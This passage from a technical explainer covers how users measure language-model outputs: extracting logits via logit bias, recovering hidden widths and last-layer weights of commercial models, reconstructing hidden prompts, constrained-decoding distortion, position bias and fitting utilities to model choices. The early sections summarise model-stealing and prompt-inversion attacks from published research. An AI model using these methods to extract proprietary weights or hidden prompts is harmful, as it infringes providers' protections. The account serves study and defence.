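At the time, OpenAI let users bias at most 300 tokens per request, so log2(300) replaces log2(l). For a range of 100 and a precision of 2^-18, the minimum is about 3.0 queries per logit. The best measured method used 3.7, so under these assumptions little improvement was possible.

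Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. Real logits probably cluster around a typical value, so a user can partly guess them, and each one provides less than log2(R/δ) bits of information. They are also far from independent, which matters much more.

### Why a few thousand logits determine all the others

A model's last layer computes the logits from a much shorter list of numbers:

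z = W h

Here h is the hidden vector, the d numbers that the rest of the network produces for the current position, and d is the model's hidden width. W is a fixed table of weights with d columns and one row for each of the V tokens. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of those columns, so all the logit vectors a model can produce lie in a space of at most d dimensions. The width is usually a few thousand, and the vocabulary can exceed 100,000.

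Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 1, and the single column of its output matrix is 0, -0.51, -1.20 and -2.30. A prompt that gives h = 1 produces the running example, and one that gives h = 2 doubles every margin. Once the user knows the column, measuring B's margin on a new prompt also gives C's and D's.

In this model, A wins whenever h is positive and D wins whenever h is negative, so B and C can't win on any prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, note that real models may also have tokens that never win, and that a user could identify them without seeing W. Ordinary greedy decoding would not output such a token on any prompt, but it would if the user blocked the tokens that score above it.

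For a real model, the user first has to collect d full logit vectors on different prompts. After that, d logits on a new prompt determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that with a service that reports five logprobs per call, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width d of 4,096, one full output would then take about 800 calls instead of 20,000.

They estimate that reaching a precision of one in a million without logprobs or this shortcut takes 800,000 calls. That figure uses a base-10 logarithm, but a search that halves the range each time would need about 2.7 million calls. The shortcut would cut this to about 109,000. The shortcut also shows why the lower limit above doesn't apply to a user who already knows the model's output space.

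### What the 2024 work revealed about the last layer

The same structure reveals the hidden width, d. The first d logit vectors a user collects usually each point in a new direction. Every later vector is a combination of earlier ones, so the user can find d by counting the independent vectors. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within 1 of the true width on five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

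With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models available in January 2024, combining logit bias with logprobs. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. OpenAI confirmed all five widths. Finlayson and colleagues separately estimated that the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo was at most about 4,650. They guessed 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up.

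Carlini and colleagues also recovered W itself for ada and babbage, at a cost of about $4 and $12, but only up to a linear transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G^-1 h)

so a model with weights W G and hidden vectors G^-1 h produces exactly the same logits. In the example with one column, halving the column and doubling h changes nothing the user can see. This ambiguity resembles the constant that a user can add to every logit, except that it involves d^2 unknown numbers instead of one. Nor is it just a quirk of the notation, because the earlier layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models) can absorb such a change.

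Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which limits G to rotations and reflections, the only transformations that keep all lengths the same. A user could therefore, in principle, recover W up to a rotation or reflection. But the computing time of Carlini and colleagues' method for this grows with the sixth power of the width in the worst case, and they demonstrated it only on a 14-million-parameter model. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. The recovered weights can't generate text without the network that produces h.

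### Compact records and model signatures

Later work also used the low dimension of the logits to compress the model's output. Each generation step produces a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, but Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, kept only about d + 1 of them. These give d margins, which are enough to calculate the full list if the model's output space is known. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces about 100,000 numbers to about 4,600. In practice they kept 100 extra tokens, chosen at random, because the rows of W for some tokens nearly duplicate information in other rows.

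The smaller records made it practical to use many generation steps at once. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these records. On a test set of programming prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, this model recovered 60% of the prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

The output space can also identify a model. Two models with different weights in the last layer have different spaces, and a full list of logprobs fits only the space of the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of a small open model and found that an output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Someone who monitors a commercial service could use this to interpret unannounced changes. If the space changes, the last layer has changed, but if only the logits change,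 the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or an earlier part of the network.

This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has recovered the space can make up logprobs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) proposes a stricter test based on the fixed length of the hidden vector. Vectors of the same length lie on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, so genuine logits lie on the ellipsoid. Someone who knows the ellipsoid can check an output by reversing the stretching and measuring whether the result has the right length. In a test with four open models and an earlier version of one of them, the true source fitted better than any other by several orders of magnitude.

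A forger would have to fit the ellipsoid to about d^2/2 outputs, where d is the model's width, or 8.4 million outputs for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. They estimated that the fitting would then take 4 years of computing for babbage-002 and 16,000 years for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B. These times are rough because they are extrapolated from tests with widths of at most 256, and nobody has proved that there is no faster method. The test also requires the provider to release logprobs and share the ellipsoid with whoever runs the test.

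### How providers responded, and what remains

Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported logprobs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that since 3 March 2024 a bias could still change the output but no longer changed the logprobs. A participant in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to about 4 March and noted that users could now get 20 logprobs per position instead of 5.

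Under the new rule, adding 5 to D's logit can still make the model return D, but the reported logprobs stay at -0.69 for A and -3.00 for D. The user can no longer use a bias to bring an unlikely token into the list of reported logprobs, which had been the efficient way to read all 100,000 logits. The change made little difference for a question with four candidate answers, because a single request without any bias gives every margin if all four are among the 20 most likely tokens.

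The binary search doesn't use logprobs, so this change didn't affect it. Its best version takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared to 0.25 with logprobs, and Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the expense of those extra queries. The search also needs greedy decoding, which OpenAI's newest reasoning models don't offer.

Major serving programs and hosted services still offer logit bias, according to documentation cited in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026). The paper uses logit bias to adapt a model rather than to measure it. It learns one fixed list of biases from sampled outputs and adds it at every step, which shifts the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Logprobs have become scarcer. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them when they wrote,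 and only for a handful of models.

One defence Carlini and colleagues suggested was to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. This would stop the extraction of logits, because blocking reveals only the order of tokens, not their margins. The order can still distinguish models with the same top choice. Model 1 and Model 2 from the previous section both return A, but one extra query with A blocked returns B from Model 1 and D from Model 2. Ten candidates have 3.6 million possible orders, so a full ranking conveys up to 21.8 bits, compared to 3.3 for the top choice alone. A user can also compare any two candidates directly by blocking all the others.

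If the service samples at random, as reasoning models do, one reply per query is no longer enough to determine the order. In the running example, blocking A at temperature 1 divides its probability among the other three tokens in proportion to their own, so B appears in 60% of replies, C in 30% and D in 10%.

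## Why restricting whole answers to a list can change their ranking

Blocking a single token leaves the ratios between the remaining tokens unchanged. Restricting a model to a list of whole answers can change those ratios if the answers are several tokens long, because the software enforces the list one token at a time. For each token, constrained decoding goes through three steps:

1. A parser, which tracks how much of an allowed answer the text already contains, lists every token that can still lead to one.
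2. The software masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token from them, either at random or greedily.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this procedure for any set of strings that a formal grammar can define. The procedure requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step. Commercial services did not provide these at the time, so users could run it only on open models. Providers now run it for their users. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface and the common open-source programs all appear to use this kind of masking. In the paper's test, masking added only 8% to the time per token.

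### Masking and conditioning give different probabilities

A user who wants the model's own preference among the listed answers needs its distribution conditioned on the list:

P(s | list) = P(s) / Z

Here P(s) is the unrestricted probability of the whole answer s, and Z is the sum of these probabilities over the list. Dividing every probability by Z keeps their ratios the same.

Masking differs from conditioning. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all eight strings have a probability of 1/8. If the list allows only strings with exactly one 1, conditioning gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of 1/3 each.

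Under masking, both digits are allowed at first, so half of the outputs start with 1, and all of these must become 100. The other half start with 0 and are divided equally between 001 and 010. The resulting probabilities are 1/4 for 001, 1/4 for 010 and 1/2 for 100.

The general formula follows from the rescaling in step 3. Let α_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Masking gives the chosen token its old probability divided by α_t. Multiplying over all n steps gives

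q(s) = P(s) / (α_1 × α_2 × ... × α_n)

where q(s) is the answer's probability under masking. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same expression. In the binary example it works out as follows:

| Answer | P(s) | Allowed probability at each step | Product | Under masking | Conditioned on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
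| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An answer therefore gains most when the model puts most of its probability on continuations that aren't on the list. Masking and conditioning agree if the products are the same for every answer, as they are for the one-token answers A, B, C and D, because these share a single step. An opening shared by all the answers also doesn't affect their ranking.

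The distortion from masking has no upper limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that starts with A or B with equal probability, where only the string AA is forbidden. Masking returns AB half the time, even if the model gives B a probability of only 0.0001 after A.

To sample correctly, the software would have to look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for choosing token v after a prefix u:

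p(v | u, list) = p(v | u) × h(uv) / h(u)

where h is the probability that the model, continuing freely, ends up with an allowed answer. In the binary example, h is 3/8 at the start, 1/2 after 0 and 1/4 after 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/8), or 2/3. Masking treats h as 1 for every allowed token. As *GrammarRL* (2026) points out, an allowed token shows only that a valid ending exists, not that the model is likely to produce it.

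For a short list, anyone who can get the logprobs of a text they supply can avoid this change in ranking. They run the model over each answer, add up its token logprobs, exponentiate the sum to get P(s), and divide by the total of P(s) over the list. This is impractical for a grammar that allows millions of strings, and it isn't possible through an interface that returns only text.

### Greedy decoding can return the wrong answer

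Suppose a list has two answers. The model gives the first token of answer 1 a probability of 0.6, but gives the rest of the answer, given that token, only 0.1. For answer 2, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5.

| | First token | Allowed ending | Whole answer | Under masking | Conditioned on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

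Constrained greedy decoding picks the first token of answer 1, which has probability 0.6, and the list then allows only one ending. It returns answer 1 every time, although answer 2 is more than three times as probable, because most of that 0.6 comes from endings that aren't on the list.

In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) found a real case in code completion. They asked a model for a function that calculates the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice, at 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. Its second, at 19.21%, was the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`. An unrelated function, `matrix_power`, had 0.20%.

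With `matrix_rank` off the list, the correct function should have been about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`. But the parser still allowed the token "matrix", which had a probability of 60.46%, because `matrix_power` is a valid name. After "matrix_", the model assigned 99.59% to "rank". The parser masked "rank", and nearly all of its probability went to "power". Masking therefore raised `matrix_power` to 57.70%, while the correct function stayed at about 20%.

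### Ways to correct the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the user samples without restriction and discards every output that isn't on the list. The remaining outputs follow the conditional distribution exactly, and the user needs only the model's text output. Each accepted answer takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 2.7 in the binary example and 3.8 in the two-answer example.

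This quickly becomes impractical for long outputs. Melcer and colleagues note that if each of d tokens has a probability p of breaking the rules, an acceptable output takes 1/(1 - p)^d attempts on average. For 200 tokens, that is about 7 attempts when p is 1% and about 28,500 when p is 5%. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is also no limit on how long a particular user may have to wait. It instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one valid output to another and approaches the right distribution over time.

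Another approach is to learn from the rejected outputs. ASAp subtracts each rejected output's probability from the tokens that led to it, so the same output can't come up again. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also excludes other invalid prefixes it finds along the way and remains exact. Both work well if a few invalid outputs account for most of the rejected probability, and badly if it is spread over very many.

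Melcer and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to 200 tokens without using a given vowel. ASAp needed 321 model calls per token of output and often hit the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words. Masking needed one call per token but often left letters out or misspelled words, such as "unches" for "inches". Their own method, which goes back only part of the way after an error, needed 4.2 calls per token. Human raters gave its texts 4.52 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.56 for masking and 4.68 for unrestricted text. The method is only approximately correct, because it adjusts the probabilities only after running into an error. Only four people rated the texts, and each text got one score.

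Li and colleagues' method, AdapTrack, also backtracks. When the parser masks a token, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of each earlier choice and keeps that choice with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it less than 1% of the time and otherwise starts again with another token.

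On 419 functions that had moved to longer names in a newer version of TensorFlow, this raised one model's greedy accuracy from 10.98% to 50.60%. The researchers built that test to provoke the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the largest relative gain was from 29.8% to 41.4%, and on two general programming benchmarks the relative gains were under 8%.

Following the model's preferences more closely doesn't correct a wrong constraint. On one of those benchmarks, StarCoder2 solved 56.7% of the problems with no constraint, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the type checker they used as the parser, which rejected some correct programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies such mismatches and finds that when the constraint fits the task, it helps a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter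 one.

Look-ahead models estimate h directly. Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, on 2 million outputs from the language model. With this simpler model they could exactly calculate the probability of reaching a valid ending, and they used the result to guide the language model. They also kept several partial answers at once, reweighting them and dropping the weaker ones as they went.

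With 16 partial answers, accuracy at calling software functions rose from 69.7% under masking to 71.6%. With eight partial answers, accuracy on database queries rose from 67.2% to 69.1%. A simpler version that only checked whether the answer could still finish within the token limit reached 69.0% on the queries, so the probability estimates added only about 0.1 percentage points there.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimated h with less computation. They trained a small classifier on 1,000 unrestricted outputs to predict, from the parser's current state and the candidate token, whether the output would be valid. They then added the logarithm of the predicted probability to the token's logit. Over 14 grammars for logical formulas, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence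 (which is zero for identical distributions). But masking was closer on one of four database queries. They did not measure whether the answers were more often correct.

ASAp did worse than masking on most of these grammars, even though it is supposed to be exact. This may be because Li and colleagues tested a different version from the one Melcer and colleagues describe, which starts over after every error. According to Li and colleagues, the version they tested continues from the current prefix and uses what it has learned only for later samples, so its early samples are still distorted.

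| Correction | What the user must have | Reported cost | Possible with text only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Random samples | 1/Z draws per accepted answer | Yes |
| Learning from rejected outputs | Token probabilities and control of decoding | Özgü and colleagues: 5.6 times as slow as masking | No |
| Backtracking | Token probabilities and control of decoding | Li and colleagues: 20% to 60% more model calls than masking | No |
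| Look-ahead model | The same, plus a trained second model | Dang and colleagues: 3 to 10 times as slow as unrestricted decoding | No |
| Parser-based correction | Logits, the parser's state and a trained classifier | Özgü and colleagues: between 15% faster and 23% slower than masking | No |

### Drafting an answer first

A text-only user can also ask for an unrestricted answer, put it into a second prompt, and apply the list or template only to the second reply. Reddy and colleagues tested this on six models. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 15.24% to 39.04% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.43% to 95.15% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

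They attribute the gain to the low α values under masking. A model about to write "The answer is" gives little probability to the opening brace of a template, and a draft makes the brace much more likely. But the brace is the same for every answer, so its probability cancels out when the answers are compared. Even perfect conditioning on the template would force the model to write the brace.

A simpler explanation is that the draft lets the model work through the problem before answering. In the paper's example, the model solves 3(2x - 1) = 81 in a template with space only for the final answer. Under masking it returns 27, the intermediate value of 2x - 1. With a draft it returns the correct answer, 14. On a harder maths benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% when the prompt only described the template and 47.6% when masking enforced it. If the model wrote out its working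 before answering in the first case, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling.

Drafting also changes what the user measures, because the second reply reflects the model's preference given one particular draft. A reasoning model's final answer similarly depends on one hidden reasoning text.

### Several wordings of one answer

Conditioning on the list gives the right probabilities for the listed strings, but these may not be the right probabilities for the answers. Suppose the model gives answer A a total probability of 0.50, divided equally among five wordings, and answer B a probability of 0.30, all on one wording. If the list contains one wording of each, A's wording has probability 0.10 and B's has 0.30, so B ranks above A.

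Listing all the wordings and adding up their probabilities solves this under true conditioning. Under masking, the sum can still be wrong because each wording has its own product of α values. With rejection sampling, a user can count every reply that means A, including wordings nobody listed.

The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way. "Boston" might be one token or two, and the model may give one split a much higher probability. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that accuracy can drop significantly when a constraint forces an unlikely split, and proposes a decoding method that avoids this.

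### Why short answers score higher

Each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities. One common correction divides the answer's total logprob by its number of tokens, or by its number of characters so that the result depends less on how the text is split into tokens. Another divides the answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "The answer is", to remove the advantage of strings that are common regardless of the question.

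Suppose the four answers in the running example have different lengths, with made-up probabilities after the neutral prompt:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Average per token | Probability after neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 5 |

The average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so B's is the fourth root of 0.30. A ranks first by total probability, B by average and D by ratio. D also ranks above A by average, because the predictable tokens at the end of a long answer raise its average.

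If the user wants to know which of these strings the model is most likely to produce, the total needs no correction. The other two scores may pick the correct answer more often, but the user can only find out by testing them on questions with known answers. Both of these scores require logprobs for text the user supplies.

With masking, once only one answer is still possible, each of its remaining tokens has a probability of 1, however many there are. If the four answers start with different tokens, only the first token matters, so length has no effect.

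### What a returned answer establishes

Constrained greedy decoding picks the most probable allowed token at every step, which limits how much more probable another listed answer can be than the returned one. If the two first differ at step t, the other answer's probability is at most that of the returned answer divided by the probability of the returned answer's tokens after step t. In the two-answer example, the ending of answer 1 has a probability of 0.1, so answer 2 can be at most 10 times as probable, and it is actually 3.3 times as probable. If the rest of the returned answer has a probability of 0.95, an answer that splits off at that step can be at most about 5% more probable. A user who sees only text can't calculate this limit because they don't know these probabilities.

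Such a user can still test for distortion by changing the list. Under true conditioning, removing one answer never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two others. In the binary example, masking returns 100 twice as often as 001, but returns them equally often once 010 is removed from the list. A few hundred random samples with each list would reveal this change. An unchanged ratio is weaker evidence that there is no distortion, because both lists may distort the ratio in the same way.

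A returned answer also doesn't show that the model would have given any of the listed answers on its own. Masking always returns an answer from the list, whether the listed answers have a combined probability of 0.9 or one in a million. A user can estimate that probability by asking the same question repeatedly without the list and counting how many replies match a listed answer.

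## Asking the model to choose between options in the prompt

A user who can't restrict the decoder can still list the candidates in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. Constrained decoding masks tokens after the model has scored them, so it doesn't change the model's scores at any one position. Listing the options changes the prompt and therefore the scores, so the model's answer can differ from what it would write if the prompt didn't mention them.

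A model can still give an answer that isn't among the options listed in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the letters offered. A user who controls the decoder can prevent this by also masking every token except the option labels.

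The two methods also differ when an option is removed. Blocking C in the running example leaves the odds of A against B at 50 to 30, but deleting C from a list in the prompt may change them. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. They scored how stable the odds between the original two remained, from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log odds, which would turn odds of 50 to 30 into about 25 to 1 or 1 to 9, depending on the direction.

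A model's choices from a list also predict its free answers imperfectly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) scored each option from a model's pairwise choices, then asked the model open questions, such as which painting from a museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the top-scoring option just over 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing from a long list. In some of the other cases, the model may have named an option that scored almost as high.

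### Position and label effects

Many models favour an option because of where it appears. Suppose the first option gets a bonus of α on top of the score for its content, u. The logit of the first label minus that of the second is then

A listed first: g_1 = (u_A - u_B) + α

B listed first: g_2 = (u_B - u_A) + α

The margin of A over B without the bonus is (g_1 - g_2)/2, and the bonus is (g_1 + g_2)/2. The table shows both for A and B from the running example, assuming that listing them in the prompt leaves their margin at 0.51. The two positive bonuses are Buchanan and Foster's estimates for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

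| Bonus for first place | Greedy choice, A first | Greedy choice, B first | Chance of A when first | Chance of A when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.30 | A | A | 69.2% | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| 1.38 | A | B | 86.9% | 29.5% | 58.2% |

If the greedy choice is A in both orders, A's margin is larger than the position bonus. If the choice changes with the order, position outweighed content, and the comparison doesn't show which option the model favours or that it favours them equally. A bonus of 1.38 corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1, so a model could favour A's content nearly four to one and still pick whichever option comes first.

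The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Averaging the probabilities pulls the result towards 50%, as the last column shows. Averaging the log odds instead gives exactly 0.51 in every row, but the user needs logprobs or many samples to do that.

Position effects can be very large when the content of the options gives no reason to choose between them. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios. Nine of the twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 8B had the most even split, at about 58 to 42.

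When models choose between different portfolios, the effect of position depends on how close the options are. In tests on seven open models, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and 42% of comparisons between portfolios with equal fitted utility. The average margins in these three groups were 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8, so the results fit a position bonus that matters only when the margin is small.

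The bonus for being listed first can change from one set of pairs to another, so a user can't measure it once and subtract it. Qwen3-8B favoured the first option on one set of portfolio pairs (a bonus of 0.30) and the second option on another (-0.97). The user has to show the model each pair in both orders, and even that removes the bonus only if it is the same in both.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret flips differently, arguing that models have learned to express indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A" or always answering "B". When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers' fitted scores also predicted other choices better when they counted flips as 50–50 choices.

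However, a simple bonus for an option's position would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o could value the car at any amount in the range where the margin between the options is smaller than the bonus. The example shows only that this range includes $3,000 and ends somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. Treating a flip as a tie is a reasonable approximation, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model learned a strategy.

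If "A" always labels the first option, reversing the options doesn't distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. Separating them takes four prompts per pair, one for each combination of option order and label order. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the label in their task.

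Comparing every pair of the four candidates in both orders takes 12 queries, and listing all four together in every order takes 24. Four rotations are enough to put each candidate in each position once, but they don't balance which candidates appear next to each other.

Asking the model for an explanation before it chooses may not reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster did this with four small models, the size of the position bonus rose in all of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The weight on expected return also rose, but by less, so position gained influence relative to content.

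### Turning choices into utilities

To summarise many pairwise choices, researchers usually give each option i a number u_i, called its utility, and fit these numbers to the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(u_j - u_i))

This is softmax with two candidates. If the logits from the running example serve as utilities, the model chooses A over B 62.5% of the time, B over C 66.7% and A over C 76.9%. The gaps in utility have to add up, so 0.51 from A to B and 0.69 from B to C make 1.20 from A to C. The six pairs among four options therefore depend on only three numbers, and the fit is poor if the observed gaps don't add up.

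Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, scaled in proportion to the temperature, to each logit and picking the highest total. Economists have used this model of choice since the 1970s. They have to infer people's utilities from behaviour, but can read an open language model's logits directly.

The Thurstone model uses normally distributed noise and lets its size differ between options. Each option has a mean utility μ and a variance σ^2, and

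P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i - μ_j) / sqrt(σ_i^2 + σ_j^2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option with a large variance gets probabilities close to 50% against most others. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant changes nothing, so the fitting method has to fix the scale. In both models, only differences between utilities matter, as with logits.

### Why consistent choices don't fix a scale

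Suppose a model under greedy decoding prefers A to B, C and D, B to C and D, and C to D, in both presentations of each pair. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Bradley-Terry gives these six results a combined probability of 0.29. Utilities of 30, 20, 10 and 0 raise it to 0.9999, and larger ones raise it further. No finite set of utilities fits best, so the fitted values grow without limit unless the fitting procedure constrains them.

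A finite best fit exists only if, however the user divides the options into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Here D never wins, so there is no finite best fit. Averaging over orders may not fix this. If A and B are the only pair whose winner changes with the order, the fit gives them equal scores, both infinitely far above C's.

Any finite scale must then come from randomness in the choices or from the fitting method. One common method subtracts a penalty for large gaps from the log-likelihood. For a single comparison that A won, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap gives a fitted gap of 1.18. With the same data, reducing the factor to 0.01 gives 2.82. Sampling at temperature 1 provides information about margins, as long as the less favored option sometimes wins. Position effects and changes of wording also produce mixed results, but these reflect sensitivity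 to the prompt as well as the margin.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They report correlations above 0.99 between the means fitted at different temperatures. This shows that the relative positions of the options are stable, but not that the scale is, because doubling all the values at one temperature would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Cycles and the conditions for a utility function

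Utilities can represent a model's preferences only if those preferences are transitive, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the choices form a cycle, and no numbers can satisfy u_A > u_B > u_C > u_A.

Economists have weaker and stronger tests for this. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out choosing A when B is available and then choosing B when A is available. The three choices in the cycle satisfy this axiom because no two of them involve the same pair. But if the model then chooses among all three options, any choice violates the axiom. For example, picking A contradicts the earlier choice of C over A.

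The generalised axiom also rules out contradictions through a chain of choices, so it detects the cycle using only choices between pairs. Economists developed it for purchases on a budget, where choosing one bundle of goods shows that it is at least as good as every other affordable bundle, and strictly better than any cheaper one. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function, increasing in every good, would make each purchase the best one affordable. Many functions usually fit the same purchases, so passing the test doesn't identify a single function. According to Mazeika and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models can choose rationally in small tasks of this kind.

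A model's choices can form a cycle because of the order in which the options are listed. A model that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". Asking each question in both orders reveals this, because all three answers flip.

Random sampling also creates cycles. With the running example's utilities, one draw from each of the three pairs among A, B and C forms a cycle 19% of the time, even though the preferences are transitive. If each choice were a fair coin toss, the rate would be 25%. A low rate of cycles is therefore evidence of wide margins as well as a consistent order.

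### How well do utilities fit real models?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, on 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed two events and asked which the model would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 249,500 prompts before any repeats, so they started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a Thurstone model to estimate each event's utility. They then chose more pairs whose estimated utilities were close or that had few comparisons.

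Larger models had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. The chance of a cycle among three events fell below 1% in the largest. Newer models show a similar fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas, including animals and public policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and area. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and, according to its subtitle, found "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

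The portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster covers a narrower set of options but measures them more precisely. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ - β(σ^2 + μ^2)

where μ is now the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For open models they read the logits directly. For the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic they repeated each prompt 20 to 50 times, as any outside user could.

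All twelve models chose the better portfolio whenever one was better on both return and risk. When two choices implied a third, eleven models made the implied choice at least 95% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 86% of the time. Choosing at random would match 50% of the time. Every model was averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011.

The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' margins on portfolio pairs chosen to make β easy to estimate. On randomly selected pairs it explained 48% to 71%, with similar values of β. The formula is therefore a useful summary of how these models trade return against risk, but it leaves much of the variation on random pairs unexplained.

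The paper also tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B after training it to have a chosen β. The method returned 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, errors of 13% and 1%. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors it reports put both outside. The estimates are still close to the targets, so the method recovers a preference well when the model follows the formula.

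### Does forcing a choice create the preference?

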